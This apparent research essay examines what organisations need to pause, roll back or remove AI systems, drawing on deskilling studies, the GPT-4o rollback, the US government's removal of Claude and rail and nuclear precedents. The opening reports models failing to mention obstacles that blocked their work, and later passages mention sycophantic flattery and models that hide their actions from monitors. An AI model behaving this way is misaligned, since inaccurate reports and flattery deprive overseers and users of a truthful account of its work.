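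OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how the model reported on its work, and customers waited seven weeks for new models. Those models still had a narrower reporting problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, includes a section on "blocker deception". In its announcement, OpenAI said the new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks and did about as well on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduce these omissions.

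When a model doesn't mention that a file is missing, how much this matters depends on the job. A programmer may find out within minutes, when the program fails to run, but an auditor may sign off accounts without ever learning that a ledger was absent. A customer deciding whether to end its pause therefore has to test the new model on the customer's own work, using cases with known answers. Someone must be able to establish those answers without the AI, so a pause eventually requires a few people who can do the work manually.

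### Skill can fade while AI use stays constant

Those few people may be losing the skill in the meantime. The best-known evidence from working professionals comes from four Polish centres that perform colonoscopies, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel with a camera. The centres introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen, and from then on the date of the examination determined whether the doctor had the tool. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without the tool in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

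Before the centres introduced the AI tool, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced no second AI tool that could explain the fall, so a pause on new deployments that began the day after the first tool was introduced would not have prevented it.

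The study cannot show that the doctors lost skill, because other things changed between the two periods it compares. The centres performed 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI, so doctors may have been more hurried or tired. Even with the tool, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier, which suggests that the workload or the mix of patients had changed. The doctors also still did nearly half of their examinations without AI in the second period, so disuse does not easily explain how experienced people lost so much skill in three months. A change of habit, such as scanning the screen less actively while waiting for a marker to appear, seems at least as likely.

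Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation, none of it modern AI. The pilots said they rarely practised scanning their instruments and controlling the aircraft by hand, but they could mostly still do both. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as tracking the aircraft's position without the map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument.

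The study tested only 16 pilots and had no record of how well they flew before they relied on automation, so it cannot show how much skill any of them lost. The pattern it found still matters for a pause, because most of the work that organisations now delegate to AI is reasoning, which is where the pilots struggled. The researchers also found signs that pilots kept these skills better if they actively followed the flight while the automation flew it.

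People who join during a pause may never learn the skills that existing staff risk losing. In the field experiment that Heydari describes, Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned the classes of nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey to practise mathematics with ordinary GPT-4, with the tutoring version or without AI (*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, 2025). During practice, students with ordinary GPT-4 scored 48% higher than those without AI, and students with the tutoring version scored 127% higher. In an exam without AI, the ordinary GPT-4 group scored 17% lower than the students who had never had it, while the tutoring group did about as well as them. Students in the ordinary GPT-4 group did not notice that they had learned less, which is a reason to test people's skills rather than ask about them. The experiment covered only four sessions, and schoolchildren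 practising for an exam have different incentives from employees.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found something similar among adults. They asked 52 programmers, most early in their careers, to complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them, and gave half an AI assistant. On a quiz taken straight afterwards without AI, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding and fixing errors, the skill that overseers of AI-written code need most. The assisted group finished the tasks only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

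Participants who handed the assistant the whole task scored poorly, while those who asked it for explanations or questioned it about its code did much better. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked more questions may have scored higher because they were keener learners. The trial was also small, lasted a single sitting, and used a chat assistant instead of the agents that now write much of the code in software firms. An agent leaves a beginner even less to do, so the effect on learning could well be larger.

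Some evidence suggests that using AI can also improve people's ability to work without it. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed more than 5,000 customer-support workers as their company introduced an AI tool that suggested replies. The workers resolved about 15% more problems an hour on average. During temporary outages, those who had used the tool still handled chats faster than they had before it arrived, and the gain was larger for those who had used it longer. They seem to have learned from the suggestions. They read each one and decided whether to send it, and the customer's next message often showed whether it had worked. Someone who approves an AI's decisions in bulk gets neither the practice of judging each one nor that feedback.

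These studies make it likely that some skills will keep fading during a pause, but they do not give a rate that managers could use for planning. The evidence that beginners learn less when AI does the task for them is stronger than the evidence that experts forget what they know.

### The case for a pause, and what people do with the time

A pause still has several advantages. It stops an organisation from handing new kinds of work to AI, so a later reversal will not have to cover them. It gives the organisation time to retrain staff, write fallback plans and find out how well its people perform without AI. It is also the easiest option to undo, because it leaves existing systems in place.

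The time a pause provides helps only if people practise working without AI. Suppose a benefits office that decides 1,000 claims a day with AI still employs the 50 caseworkers it would need to decide them by hand. If a tenth of those caseworkers leave each year, and their replacements never learn to decide a claim unaided, only about 36 people will be able to do so after three years. The office could then decide only about 720 claims a day without AI, even though its use of AI had not changed.

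Regular practice would take up a small part of the office's work. If each of the 50 caseworkers spent one day a month deciding claims by hand, they would decide 1,000 of the roughly 20,000 monthly claims, or 5%. None of the studies shows whether a day a month is enough, and the Polish doctors' results fell although they worked unaided far more often than that. How people practise may matter as much as how long they spend on it. The office could have caseworkers record their own decision before they see the AI's, and then tell them which was right. This would also show which caseworkers can still do the work.

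Managers have a reason to skip practice days, because the AI is still available during a pause and works faster than people do. On a practice day, people take work back from the AI for a few hours, so a pause that preserves their skills already includes a small amount of selective removal.

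## What does a return to an earlier or weaker model require?

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Within two days, the company concluded that this was unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. The next day it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

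When OpenAI rolled back the update, users did not have to do anything. OpenAI still had the previous version, which had been running a week earlier, and nobody had had time to build anything around the update or give it new work. A rollback is harder when a model has been in use for months. Engineers have to restore the old model and adapt everything they built around the new one, people have to take back the work the old model cannot do, and overseers have to learn which mistakes the old model makes.

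OpenAI could have avoided the rollback if it had trusted its testers. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the standard tests looked good and a small trial suggested that users liked the update. The company had no specific test for flattery, so it relied on the results it had. The testers had used the old version extensively and noticed a fault that the tests did not measure. An organisation deciding whether to roll back needs people with that experience.

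### Restoring the old version

Returning to old software can make a fault worse. Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 after its trading software ran out of control for about 45 minutes. The software was conventional automation, not modern AI. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, described the failure in an October 2013 order.

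Knight had just installed new code on the servers that split up customers' orders and sent them to exchanges. A flag, or marker, on each order activated the new code. The same flag had once switched on an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had never deleted. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers. When the market opened, flagged orders started Power Peg on the eighth, which kept buying and selling because it received no signal that it had already filled the orders.

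Knight's staff then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers still held Power Peg, and flagged orders kept arriving, so all eight servers now had the fault. The staff had rolled back the code without considering that the incoming orders had changed too. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide staff in such an incident and had relied on its technology team to work out the problem while the market was open.

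Suppose a company lets a new AI model delete customer records without asking, because it has proved careful, and then returns to an older, less careful model. If the engineers change only the model, the older one will also be able to delete records without asking. They have to check what the current model can access, what instructions it receives and what other software requires from it, and then decide which of these to change back.

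They also need an old model to return to. Knight still had its old code, but an organisation that rents a model depends on the supplier to keep offering earlier versions. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but so many users complained that it restored GPT-4o for paying users within days. In February 2026 it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again, along with GPT-4.1, although developers could still use GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's programming interface.

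Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights, or learned parameters, of all its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. This makes it possible to return to a withdrawn model, but customers cannot use it until engineers find machines to run it on and test the service again. A customer that plans to fall back on an earlier model therefore needs to know how long the supplier will keep that model running and how quickly the supplier could restore it after withdrawing it.

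### The removal of Claude from the US government

The US government's removal of Claude in 2026 is the largest recent case of an organisation replacing a model that people had built their work around. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being able to use it for all lawful purposes. On 27 February, President Donald Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk to national security. Staff had to give up a model that many of them thought worked well.

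Within weeks, the State Department moved its internal chatbot, StateChat, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, according to Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat*. Employees who had set up their own assistants on Claude had until 6 March to move them to another approved model. After the change, the chatbot's data ended in May 2024 instead of June 2025. Unless someone gave it newer documents, StateChat would have no information about the fall of Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria in December 2024.

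This was a step down as well as a change of supplier, since OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 about five months before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5. The missing year of data is at least easy to explain to staff, who can look up anything that happened after a given date. But they have to remember to do so, because a model with old data may describe a fallen government as if it were still in power.

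The Pentagon had more to replace. Its staff used Claude mainly to sift, summarise and find patterns in large numbers of intelligence reports, a source told CBS News (*Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*). On 6 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems, including those for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Davies could allow exemptions "in rare and extraordinary circumstances", according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). To get one, commanders had to show that the work was critical to a mission and had no viable alternative, so any exemption would have kept Claude where it was hardest to replace.

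Forecasts of how long the removal would take varied widely. Sources told Defense One before the ban that replacing what Claude did could take three months, or twelve months or longer (Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools*). Operators would have to change how they fed data to the models and check that each replacement worked as the military expected. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March that even starting to move operations in Iran away from Anthropic's products would take more than a month, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

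A source close to Palantir, the defence company that hosted Claude on secure military networks, told Scientific American that swapping models was simple (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*). But Palantir's Maven, a platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, relied on prompts and workflows that people had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software, a source said in a March report carried by Air Force Times. Pentagon developers also used Claude Code widely, so they lost a programming tool while they had software to rewrite.

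The same report said staff were using Microsoft Excel to do by hand some tasks they had previously given to Claude, such as searching large data sets. Developers expected to lose the AI agents they had made for sifting data. The staff still knew how to use a spreadsheet and got the work done, but one official called the change wasteful.

Others put off the change. One Pentagon technologist said some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to build new workflows. The chief information officer of another federal agency also planned to delay, expecting Anthropic and the government to settle their dispute. Delaying was reasonable, because anyone who dismantled a workflow might have had to rebuild it a few months later. Anthropic was also challenging the ban in court, and the outcome was uncertain until 25 September, when an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's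 designation two to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

The deadline also moved twice. Hegseth's six months would have ended on 27 August, but Davies's first memo set the deadline at 2 September. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reports that Davies issued a nearly identical memo on 2 April, which restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September. The Air Force took until 21 May to issue its own order, which was less than a page long. Its research laboratory sent contractors a formal notice on 9 July, more than halfway through the 180 days, although some contractors had apparently heard earlier.

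Contractors first had to find out where they used Claude. Software companies buy parts of their products from each other, so a contractor might not know that a program it used sent requests to Anthropic. The Air Force laboratory gave contractors until 1 August to report every use and until 1 September to remove them all. The Pentagon had a similar problem. When Defense One wrote about the dispute, the Pentagon was reportedly asking its commands how much they relied on Anthropic.

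Accounts differ on when Claude left Maven. On 10 September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the move was complete and that all the Maven work had moved "months ago" (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The BBC's sources said the military was still using Claude in early October, including in operations against Iran, according to 吳 (2026) in *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*, a report for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. They said Claude sorted satellite and drone images and helped identify possible targets, which is also what Maven is for. The two accounts conflict if these sources meant Maven, but both could be right if they meant other systems among the 10% that had not yet moved.

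By 12 October, a little over seven months after Hegseth's announcement, the Pentagon had confirmed that it no longer used Anthropic's products. The most pessimistic forecast was wrong, at least for the removal as a whole. Joe Saunders, who runs the defence contractor RunSafe Security, had said that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months.

For the Pentagon, this was a change of supplier and only partly a step down. It replaced Claude with models from OpenAI and xAI, which both companies kept improving during those months. Michael, who had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had an interest in the switch going well, said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. But in March, an IT contractor had called Claude the best model and complained that Grok often gave inconsistent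 answers to the same question. Users may have changed their minds as the replacements improved, but nobody has published a test that compares their work before and after the switch.

Another official, however, told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed restrictions on the Pentagon's own AI platform, GenAI.mil, such as not being able to build agents or connect the AI to an email inbox. A strong model would have made little difference under those restrictions.

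Michael also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake. If the Pentagon had already been running a second approved model on its classified networks, it could have moved some work within days and tested the replacement before needing it. Staff would also have known some of the ways the second model failed.

### How much work would people have to take back?

METR measures a model by its time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. The best model had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models had reached up to 27 hours. Most of the test tasks are in software.

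These figures allow a rough estimate of how much work would return to people if a software team went back from the best model of November 2026 to that of March 2025. Suppose that a model with a horizon of h hours completes a task that takes a skilled person t hours with this probability:

p = h / (h + t)

The formula gives a 50% chance of success when the task is as long as the horizon, as METR's definition requires. It also gives the March 2025 model an 80% chance of completing a 15-minute task, close to what METR found at the time. Applying the formula to the newer models assumes that their success rate falls with task length in the same way.

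| Length of task for a skilled person | Completed by the older model, out of 100 | Completed by the newer model, out of 100 | Extra tasks for people | Hours of skilled work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80 | 99 | 19 | 5 |
| 1 hour | 50 | 96 | 46 | 46 |
| 8 hours | 11 | 77 | 66 | 530 |
| 27 hours | 4 | 50 | 46 | 1,250 |

Nearly all the extra work comes from long tasks. A team that gave the newer model 100 eight-hour tasks a month would need about three more full-time people after the rollback, while a team with 100 fifteen-minute tasks would have less than one extra day of work. A manager therefore could not use the average hours AI saves per employee to work out which teams need more staff.

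The amount of work returned to people also depends on how far back the organisation goes. METR found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Going back by one doubling, to a model with a horizon of 13.5 hours, would return about 14 of the 100 eight-hour tasks instead of 66. An organisation that keeps the previous version available therefore has a much easier rollback than one that has to go back a year and a half.

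The estimate has several weaknesses. METR used new, harder tasks for the 27-hour figure, so the two horizons come from different tests. Benchmark tasks have clear instructions and checkable answers, while much office work does not. A result that is right half the time may be useful for a program that engineers can test, but not for a legal opinion, so an organisation may never have delegated some of the tasks in the table. The estimate also assumes skilled people working at full speed, which staff may no longer do after a year without writing code themselves.

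It leaves out the work of deciding which tasks to take back. The older model would attempt all 100 eight-hour tasks and fail at 89, and its output would not necessarily show which. Someone could check every result, but it would usually take less work not to give the model the long tasks. That requires people who can judge how hard a task will be before anyone has done it.

The tasks that return to people are also the harder ones. Suppose the benefits office with 1,000 claims a day goes back to a model that can decide only the 800 simplest. Ten caseworkers could decide the other 200 at the usual rate of 20 each per day. But if those claims involve disputed incomes or missing documents and take twice as long, the office needs 20 caseworkers, and all of them must be good at difficult claims. New recruits could not start with easy claims, because the older model still decides those.

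People may never have done some of the work. Retired Admiral Mark Montgomery told CBS News in March that the US military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day, using AI for analysis that used to take days. If a weaker model could not keep up, returning to the military's former staffing would not be enough, because those staff never worked at that rate. The military would have to examine fewer targets, accept less careful analysis or find many more analysts.

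### Overseers have to learn different mistakes

Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, studies automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on machines. She told Scientific American that the risk of automation bias might rise slightly in the early stages of replacing Claude. People who have used a model for months learn which of its answers need checking. After the switch, they will keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement makes different ones. According to the magazine, the transition would affect the heaviest users most, since they had built the most customised workflows and knew Claude's weaknesses best.

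An experiment in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) supports this concern. Online workers played a game in which an AI called Marvin labelled objects as defective or not. For each object, a worker could accept Marvin's label or give up the chance of a reward in exchange for the correct answer. Accepting a correct label earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one lost 16 cents. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so a worker who always accepted its label would on average earn nothing. To make money, workers had to learn when Marvin went wrong, for example on blue squares.

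The game lasted 150 rounds, and after 75 the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85% for three groups of workers. In the first group, Marvin's mistakes still followed the same pattern. In the second, Marvin made fewer of its old mistakes and no new kinds. For example, it still erred on small blue squares but no longer on large ones. In the third, Marvin also began to err on objects it used to get right. This third group did worse than workers whose AI received no update, even though its AI was more accurate. Workers did better after the update that introduced no new mistakes.

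Performance settled again as workers learned the new pattern. But they saw the result of every decision immediately, while an intelligence analyst may wait weeks to learn whether a summary left out something important, or may never find out. Analysts would probably take much longer to adjust. The game was also designed so that nobody could become an expert at judging the objects. Real experts can sometimes spot a wrong answer from their own knowledge, even if they know nothing about the model.

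The experiment tested an upgrade, and a rollback is likely to cause more trouble. Bansal and colleagues measure how well a new model fits its users' experience with a compatibility score, the share of cases the current model gets right that its replacement also gets right. An upgrade can score 100% if the better model adds no new mistakes, but a return to a less accurate model always scores lower. If the current model is right in 95 of 100 cases and the older one in 80, the older one must be wrong in at least 15 of the 95 cases the current model gets right, so its score is at most 80/95, or about 84%.

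Actual compatibility scores may be much lower. The researchers trained simple prediction models on 200 examples and then on 5,000, using data on reoffending, credit and hospital deaths. The later models were better overall, but the scores ranged from 40% to 76%. The researchers could raise compatibility by penalising new mistakes during training, sometimes with little loss of accuracy. An organisation cannot easily retrain an old model during an emergency, but if it has several, it can use the score to choose the one whose behaviour will surprise its staff least.

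People who used the older model may remember some of its weaknesses, which is an advantage of going back to it rather than changing supplier. Those who joined since will have to learn them. A model's average score can also hide large differences in how well it works for different users. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, found that tailoring an update to particular users improved the balance between compatibility and accuracy by about 20% on average, but by up to 300% for some. In a hospital, a doctor who mostly treats elderly patients may find an older model much worse than its overall accuracy suggests, while a colleague who treats younger patients may hardly notice the change.

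An older model may have the advantage of being easier to oversee. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. This matters most when an organisation rolls back because the current model hides what it is doing, provided that the older model does not do the same.

More mistakes can get through with an older model even if it is easier to oversee. Suppose the newer model makes 5 mistakes in 100 answers and overseers catch two, so three get through. If the older model makes 15, overseers must catch 12 to do as well. They would have to raise their catch rate from 40% to 80% just after the rollback has made their experience less useful. An organisation might still accept more ordinary mistakes to get rid of a model that conceals serious ones.

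Overseers can learn about the older model before they have to rely on it. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners*, a post about the Bansal study, recommends explaining to users how a model has changed when an update reduces compatibility too much. To prepare such an explanation before a rollback, staff could run the older model on several hundred recent cases with known answers and list those that only the current model gets right. At the hospital, these might mostly involve elderly patients on several medicines, so the doctors would know to check the older model's answers for those patients on the first morning.

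## What does removing AI from selected high-stakes functions require?

When an organisation removes AI from one function, people have to take over all of that function's work, both easy and hard, while AI stays in use elsewhere. When Pentagon staff lost Claude and went back to searching data in spreadsheets, the main effect was that the work took longer. But in a high-stakes function, such as driving a train or deciding whether to cut off someone's income, the people who take over have to be good enough at the work from the first day.

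Suppose the benefits office that decides 1,000 claims a day keeps its AI for ordinary claims but removes it from suspected fraud cases, where a mistake can leave a family without money for food. The office first has to find every place where AI affects those cases. The obvious one is the model that gives each claim a risk score, but another model may sort the claims investigators see or summarise the files they read, and a bank may send alerts from its own AI. If the office switches off only the risk score, AI will still determine much of what investigators notice.

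The office also needs people who can investigate fraud without AI. The Polish colonoscopy study suggests that experience alone doesn't prove they can, so the office should test its investigators on old cases with known outcomes before relying on them.

Forms and routines have to change too. If the office's rules send every claim with a score above 80 to an investigator, somebody has to write a new rule for choosing which claims to investigate once there are no scores. The rule used before the AI may refer to laws that have since changed.

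Managers then have to decide which tasks AI may still do. Letting it search for documents saves time, but an investigator who sees only the documents the AI selects may reach the conclusion the AI would have reached. To avoid this, managers could limit the AI to tasks whose results are easy to check, such as adding up payments.

### An accounting firm that did not know what its software did

A Finnish accounting firm with almost 1,000 employees went through such a removal without most of this preparation, though its software was conventional automation rather than modern AI. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) first described the case, and *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023) followed up with more interviews. Both papers use the pseudonym AccComp for the firm.

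The software handled fixed assets, such as buildings, machines and cars. Companies spread the cost of these assets over the years they use them, which accountants call depreciation. In Finland, the amount a company deducts in its accounts can differ from the amount it deducts for tax. Accountants have to track the difference because its source is hard to trace once it has built up for several years. The software calculated both amounts and produced a completed copy of the tax form. An accountant with 15 years at the firm, whom the researchers call Sue, recalled that she didn't have to think about anything.

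AccComp had taken some precautions. The software could explain its calculations, and the firm appointed one accountant as "key user" to attend outside training and teach the others. But the accountants rarely opened the explanations. Amy, another accountant, often didn't pay attention during training because the software would apply any new rule anyway. The accountants began sending the software's reports to the tax agency without checking them, although they were legally responsible for the figures.

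In 2015, managers retired the software after seven years of use, according to the follow-up study, or more than ten, according to the first paper. It had not failed, but managers wanted one accounting system for the whole firm. The new system had no functions for fixed assets, so accountants had to do that work in Excel.

While the firm was preparing the change, the accountants asked for features they wanted in the new system, but they could not list everything the old one had done. The firm decided against what people described as a "luxury feature", which had allocated the differences between accounting and tax depreciation. Nobody made these allocations by hand, because nobody knew they were needed.

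Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking why figures in the balance sheets did not match. One client asked how it could trust the firm's numbers. The key user, unhappy about the decision to retire the software, had already left. AccComp still had to hire consultants from the software's maker, who traced the missing amounts and produced correct tax reports.

The accountants then taught themselves the work. They could still open old client records in the retired software, so they copied its tax forms into Excel and worked backwards from the results to the method. This solved some of the simpler cases. They also studied tax rules, asked colleagues in other departments and wrote manuals. Managers ran workshops on example cases and, this time, made training compulsory. By mid-2017, about two years after the change, the accountants' skills were clearly improving. AccComp then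 tried to automate some of the repetitive steps again, but expected its accountants to understand the whole process.

The researchers use "deskilling" or "skill erosion" to describe several different problems. Sue had forgotten how to do parts of the work. Amy had never learned them, because she had not handled fixed assets before the software arrived. Neither they nor their managers had known about the allocations. A skills test before the removal would have exposed Sue's and Amy's gaps, but finding the missing allocations would have required a complete list of what the software did.

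*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* explains why nobody noticed the loss of skill earlier. Relying on the software made the work easier, so accountants paid less attention and their skills faded, which made the work seem harder to do without the software. The firm's results were good, so managers saw no reason to enforce training. Because skill is difficult to measure, the paper suggests looking for three warning signs, all of which AccComp's accountants would have shown well before 2015: workers don't know what steps the system performs, don't keep up with the rules of their field, and don't check the system's output.

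The evidence comes from interviews with 16 people, and the first paper drew on only three who had used both systems. Nobody ever tested the accountants' skills, so estimates of how much skill they lost and recovered rely on their memories. The errors in the balance sheets are firmer evidence because clients and the tax agency noticed them independently.

### What the Washington Metro removed and what it kept

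On 22 June 2009, a Washington Metro train under automatic control ran into a stopped train near Fort Totten station. Nine people died, including the driver of the moving train. The control system dated from the 1970s and was not modern AI. Metro ordered drivers to run all trains by hand until it could be sure the system was reliable, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010). Manual driving lasted almost 16 years on most of the network.

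Passengers made around 600,000 trips a day, but Metro could switch to manual driving without hiring anyone because every train already had a driver. In automatic mode, drivers watched the console and the track in case something went wrong. They also knew how to drive by hand, which the rules allowed with the control centre's permission. It is less clear how much recent practice they had, since Metro normally required automatic mode whenever a train carried passengers. In 1996, after a train overran a station and its driver died, federal investigators had examined whether Metro's decision to end routine manual driving was safe.

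In 2009, drivers took over acceleration and braking, but the automatic protection system still set a maximum speed for each stretch of track and guarded against drivers exceeding it. Metro also had a fully manual mode without this protection, but used it only when faulty equipment left no alternative.

Keeping the protection made the drivers' job easier, but the protection was what had failed. Metro's track is divided into blocks, each with an electrical circuit that detects trains. Near Fort Totten, a faulty circuit did not detect the stopped train, so the system did not send a stop signal to the train behind it. Someone driving that train by hand would have received the same wrong speed limit and had to spot the stopped train by eye. The driver of the stopped train was already driving by hand, against the rules.

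Federal investigators warned within weeks that the system could be unsafe in either automatic or manual mode, according to a press report reposted by the rail union BLET. Trains' *Only minor issues reported as DC Metrorail automation returns* (2024) notes that the automatic driving Metro had switched off turned out not to be at fault.

Metro needed its signal engineers more than its drivers to catch further detection failures. Twice a day, it ran a program that searched data from its 3,000 track circuits for trains the circuits had stopped detecting, and engineers reviewed the results seven days a week. Similarly, if a benefits office banned AI from fraud decisions but kept using AI-written case summaries, its investigators could do their own work perfectly and still be misled unless someone checked the summaries against the original files.

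After the crash, Metro also simplified a routine for its drivers by requiring all of them to pull forward to the eight-car marker. Six-car trains had previously stopped at a different point on the platform. The driver of the stopped train had long preferred the eight-car marker, because stopping there ensured that the whole train was inside the station before the doors opened, whatever its length. In August 2008, before the rule changed, Metro had taken him off duty three times for stopping there by hand.

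The report that BLET reposted estimated that manual driving could add a couple of minutes to a train's trip from one end of a line to the other. Manual driving also cost more and gave passengers a rougher ride, judging by the benefits of automation described in METRO Magazine's *D.C. Metro bringing back computer-driven trains 5 years after fatal crash* (2014).

Bringing automatic driving back was much harder than removing it. In 2014, Metro planned to start by running about six Red Line trains a day automatically, outside rush hour. In 2022, it planned to restore automatic driving on the Red Line in spring 2023 and on the other lines by the end of that year, according to Trains' *DC Metrorail seeks return to automated train operation* (2022). Automatic driving returned to the Red Line in December 2024 and to the last lines in June 2025, according to Vantuono, in *WMATA Restores ATO to All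 Lines*.

Before returning to automatic driving, Metro had to certify that it was safe, while its regulator reviewed the work and followed up on problems found in audits of signals, railcars and operations. Metro also had to define when drivers would still drive by hand, such as in bad weather (Washington Metrorail Safety Commission, 2024). Many drivers hired since 2009 had probably never supervised an automatic train with passengers on board, so they would have had to learn how.

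The trains still had their automatic mode during those years, so Metro had to stop people from using it. One driver switched it on in March 2023 out of "curiosity" and did not return to duty, according to Trains' *Metrorail rail operator who used automated system is out, safety agency says* (2023). An office worker who can still open a banned AI tool in another browser tab has a stronger motive than curiosity, because the tool would save hours of work.

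Metro's experience shows that people can take back a safety-critical function across a whole network and perform it for years. But Metro had kept a trained person in every cab, so its experience is weak evidence about organisations that cut staff when they automate.

### Can people act in time?

Companies that run American nuclear plants must show in advance that people can replace a failed automatic system, though this automation is not modern AI either. A software fault could disable every copy of a reactor's automatic protection at once. A company may propose that operators would then do the work by hand, for example by starting a cooling pump. Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) judge such proposals using a method in the *Standard Review Plan for the Review of Safety Analysis Reports*, their handbook for licence reviews. The method is now in an attachment to chapter 18,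 which replaced Appendix 18-A (NRC, 2016).

Operators must be able to finish before the plant runs out of time, with some to spare:

time required + margin < time available

Engineers calculate the time available from how the plant would behave in the accident. They estimate the time required by splitting the work into small steps, such as acknowledging an alarm, choosing a procedure and checking that a valve is open. They have to include diagnosis, communication and walking to equipment, and may rely only on alarms and controls that would still work. If the plan needs more people than the minimum crew, the estimate must include the time to call in the extra people.

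The margin between the time available and the time required allows for mistakes and uncertainty. One acceptable margin is the longest time operators would need to recover from any single plausible error. NRC staff examine the plan more closely if the margin is less than about 30 minutes.

The company then has to test its estimate with real crews on a simulator that reproduces the plant's control room. At a plant already running, every crew takes part. Their average time must be no longer than the estimate, and each crew's time plus the margin must be less than the time available.

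Suppose operators have 30 minutes to start a cooling pump by hand. Engineers estimate that this takes 16 minutes: two to acknowledge the alarm, five to find the cause and choose a procedure, six to check the valves and three to start the pump. The worst plausible mistake would take ten minutes to correct. The estimated total is then 26 minutes, which is within the limit, and five crews try the procedure to test the estimate.

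| Crew | Minutes taken | Minutes with margin | Under 30 minutes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 22 | Yes |
| B | 13 | 23 | Yes |
| C | 14 | 24 | Yes |
| D | 15 | 25 | Yes |
| E | 21 | 31 | No |

The average of 15 minutes is better than the estimate, but the plan fails because crew E could be on duty when the accident happens. The company could retrain crew E or simplify the procedure, then test again. If it cannot find a manual plan that works, NRC advises it to consider automation.

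A company that passes must keep monitoring whether its operators could still do the work, although it need not repeat the full test. AccComp did nothing comparable, and its managers learned what their accountants had forgotten only after retiring the software.

Simulator tests probably somewhat overstate how well crews would perform. People in a simulator expect something to go wrong, so they may react faster than a crew that has watched a plant run normally for months.

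An organisation could apply the same test before it removes AI from any function with a deadline. For the benefits office, the time available might be how many days a family can keep paying its rent after its benefits stop. But the inequality covers only one action at a time. An investigator might finish any single case in time but still fall behind with 200 of them. The NRC therefore assesses workload separately. It warns that a heavily loaded crew may do everything correctly and on time but have little capacity left if another problem arises.

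### What outlasts the AI

Even when people can do the work in time, the AI system may still influence them after its removal. In *AI Debris*, Frimpong (2026) uses the title term for the effects of an AI system that persist after an organisation withdraws it. The paper divides these effects into six kinds, including lost skills, for which it cites the AccComp study.

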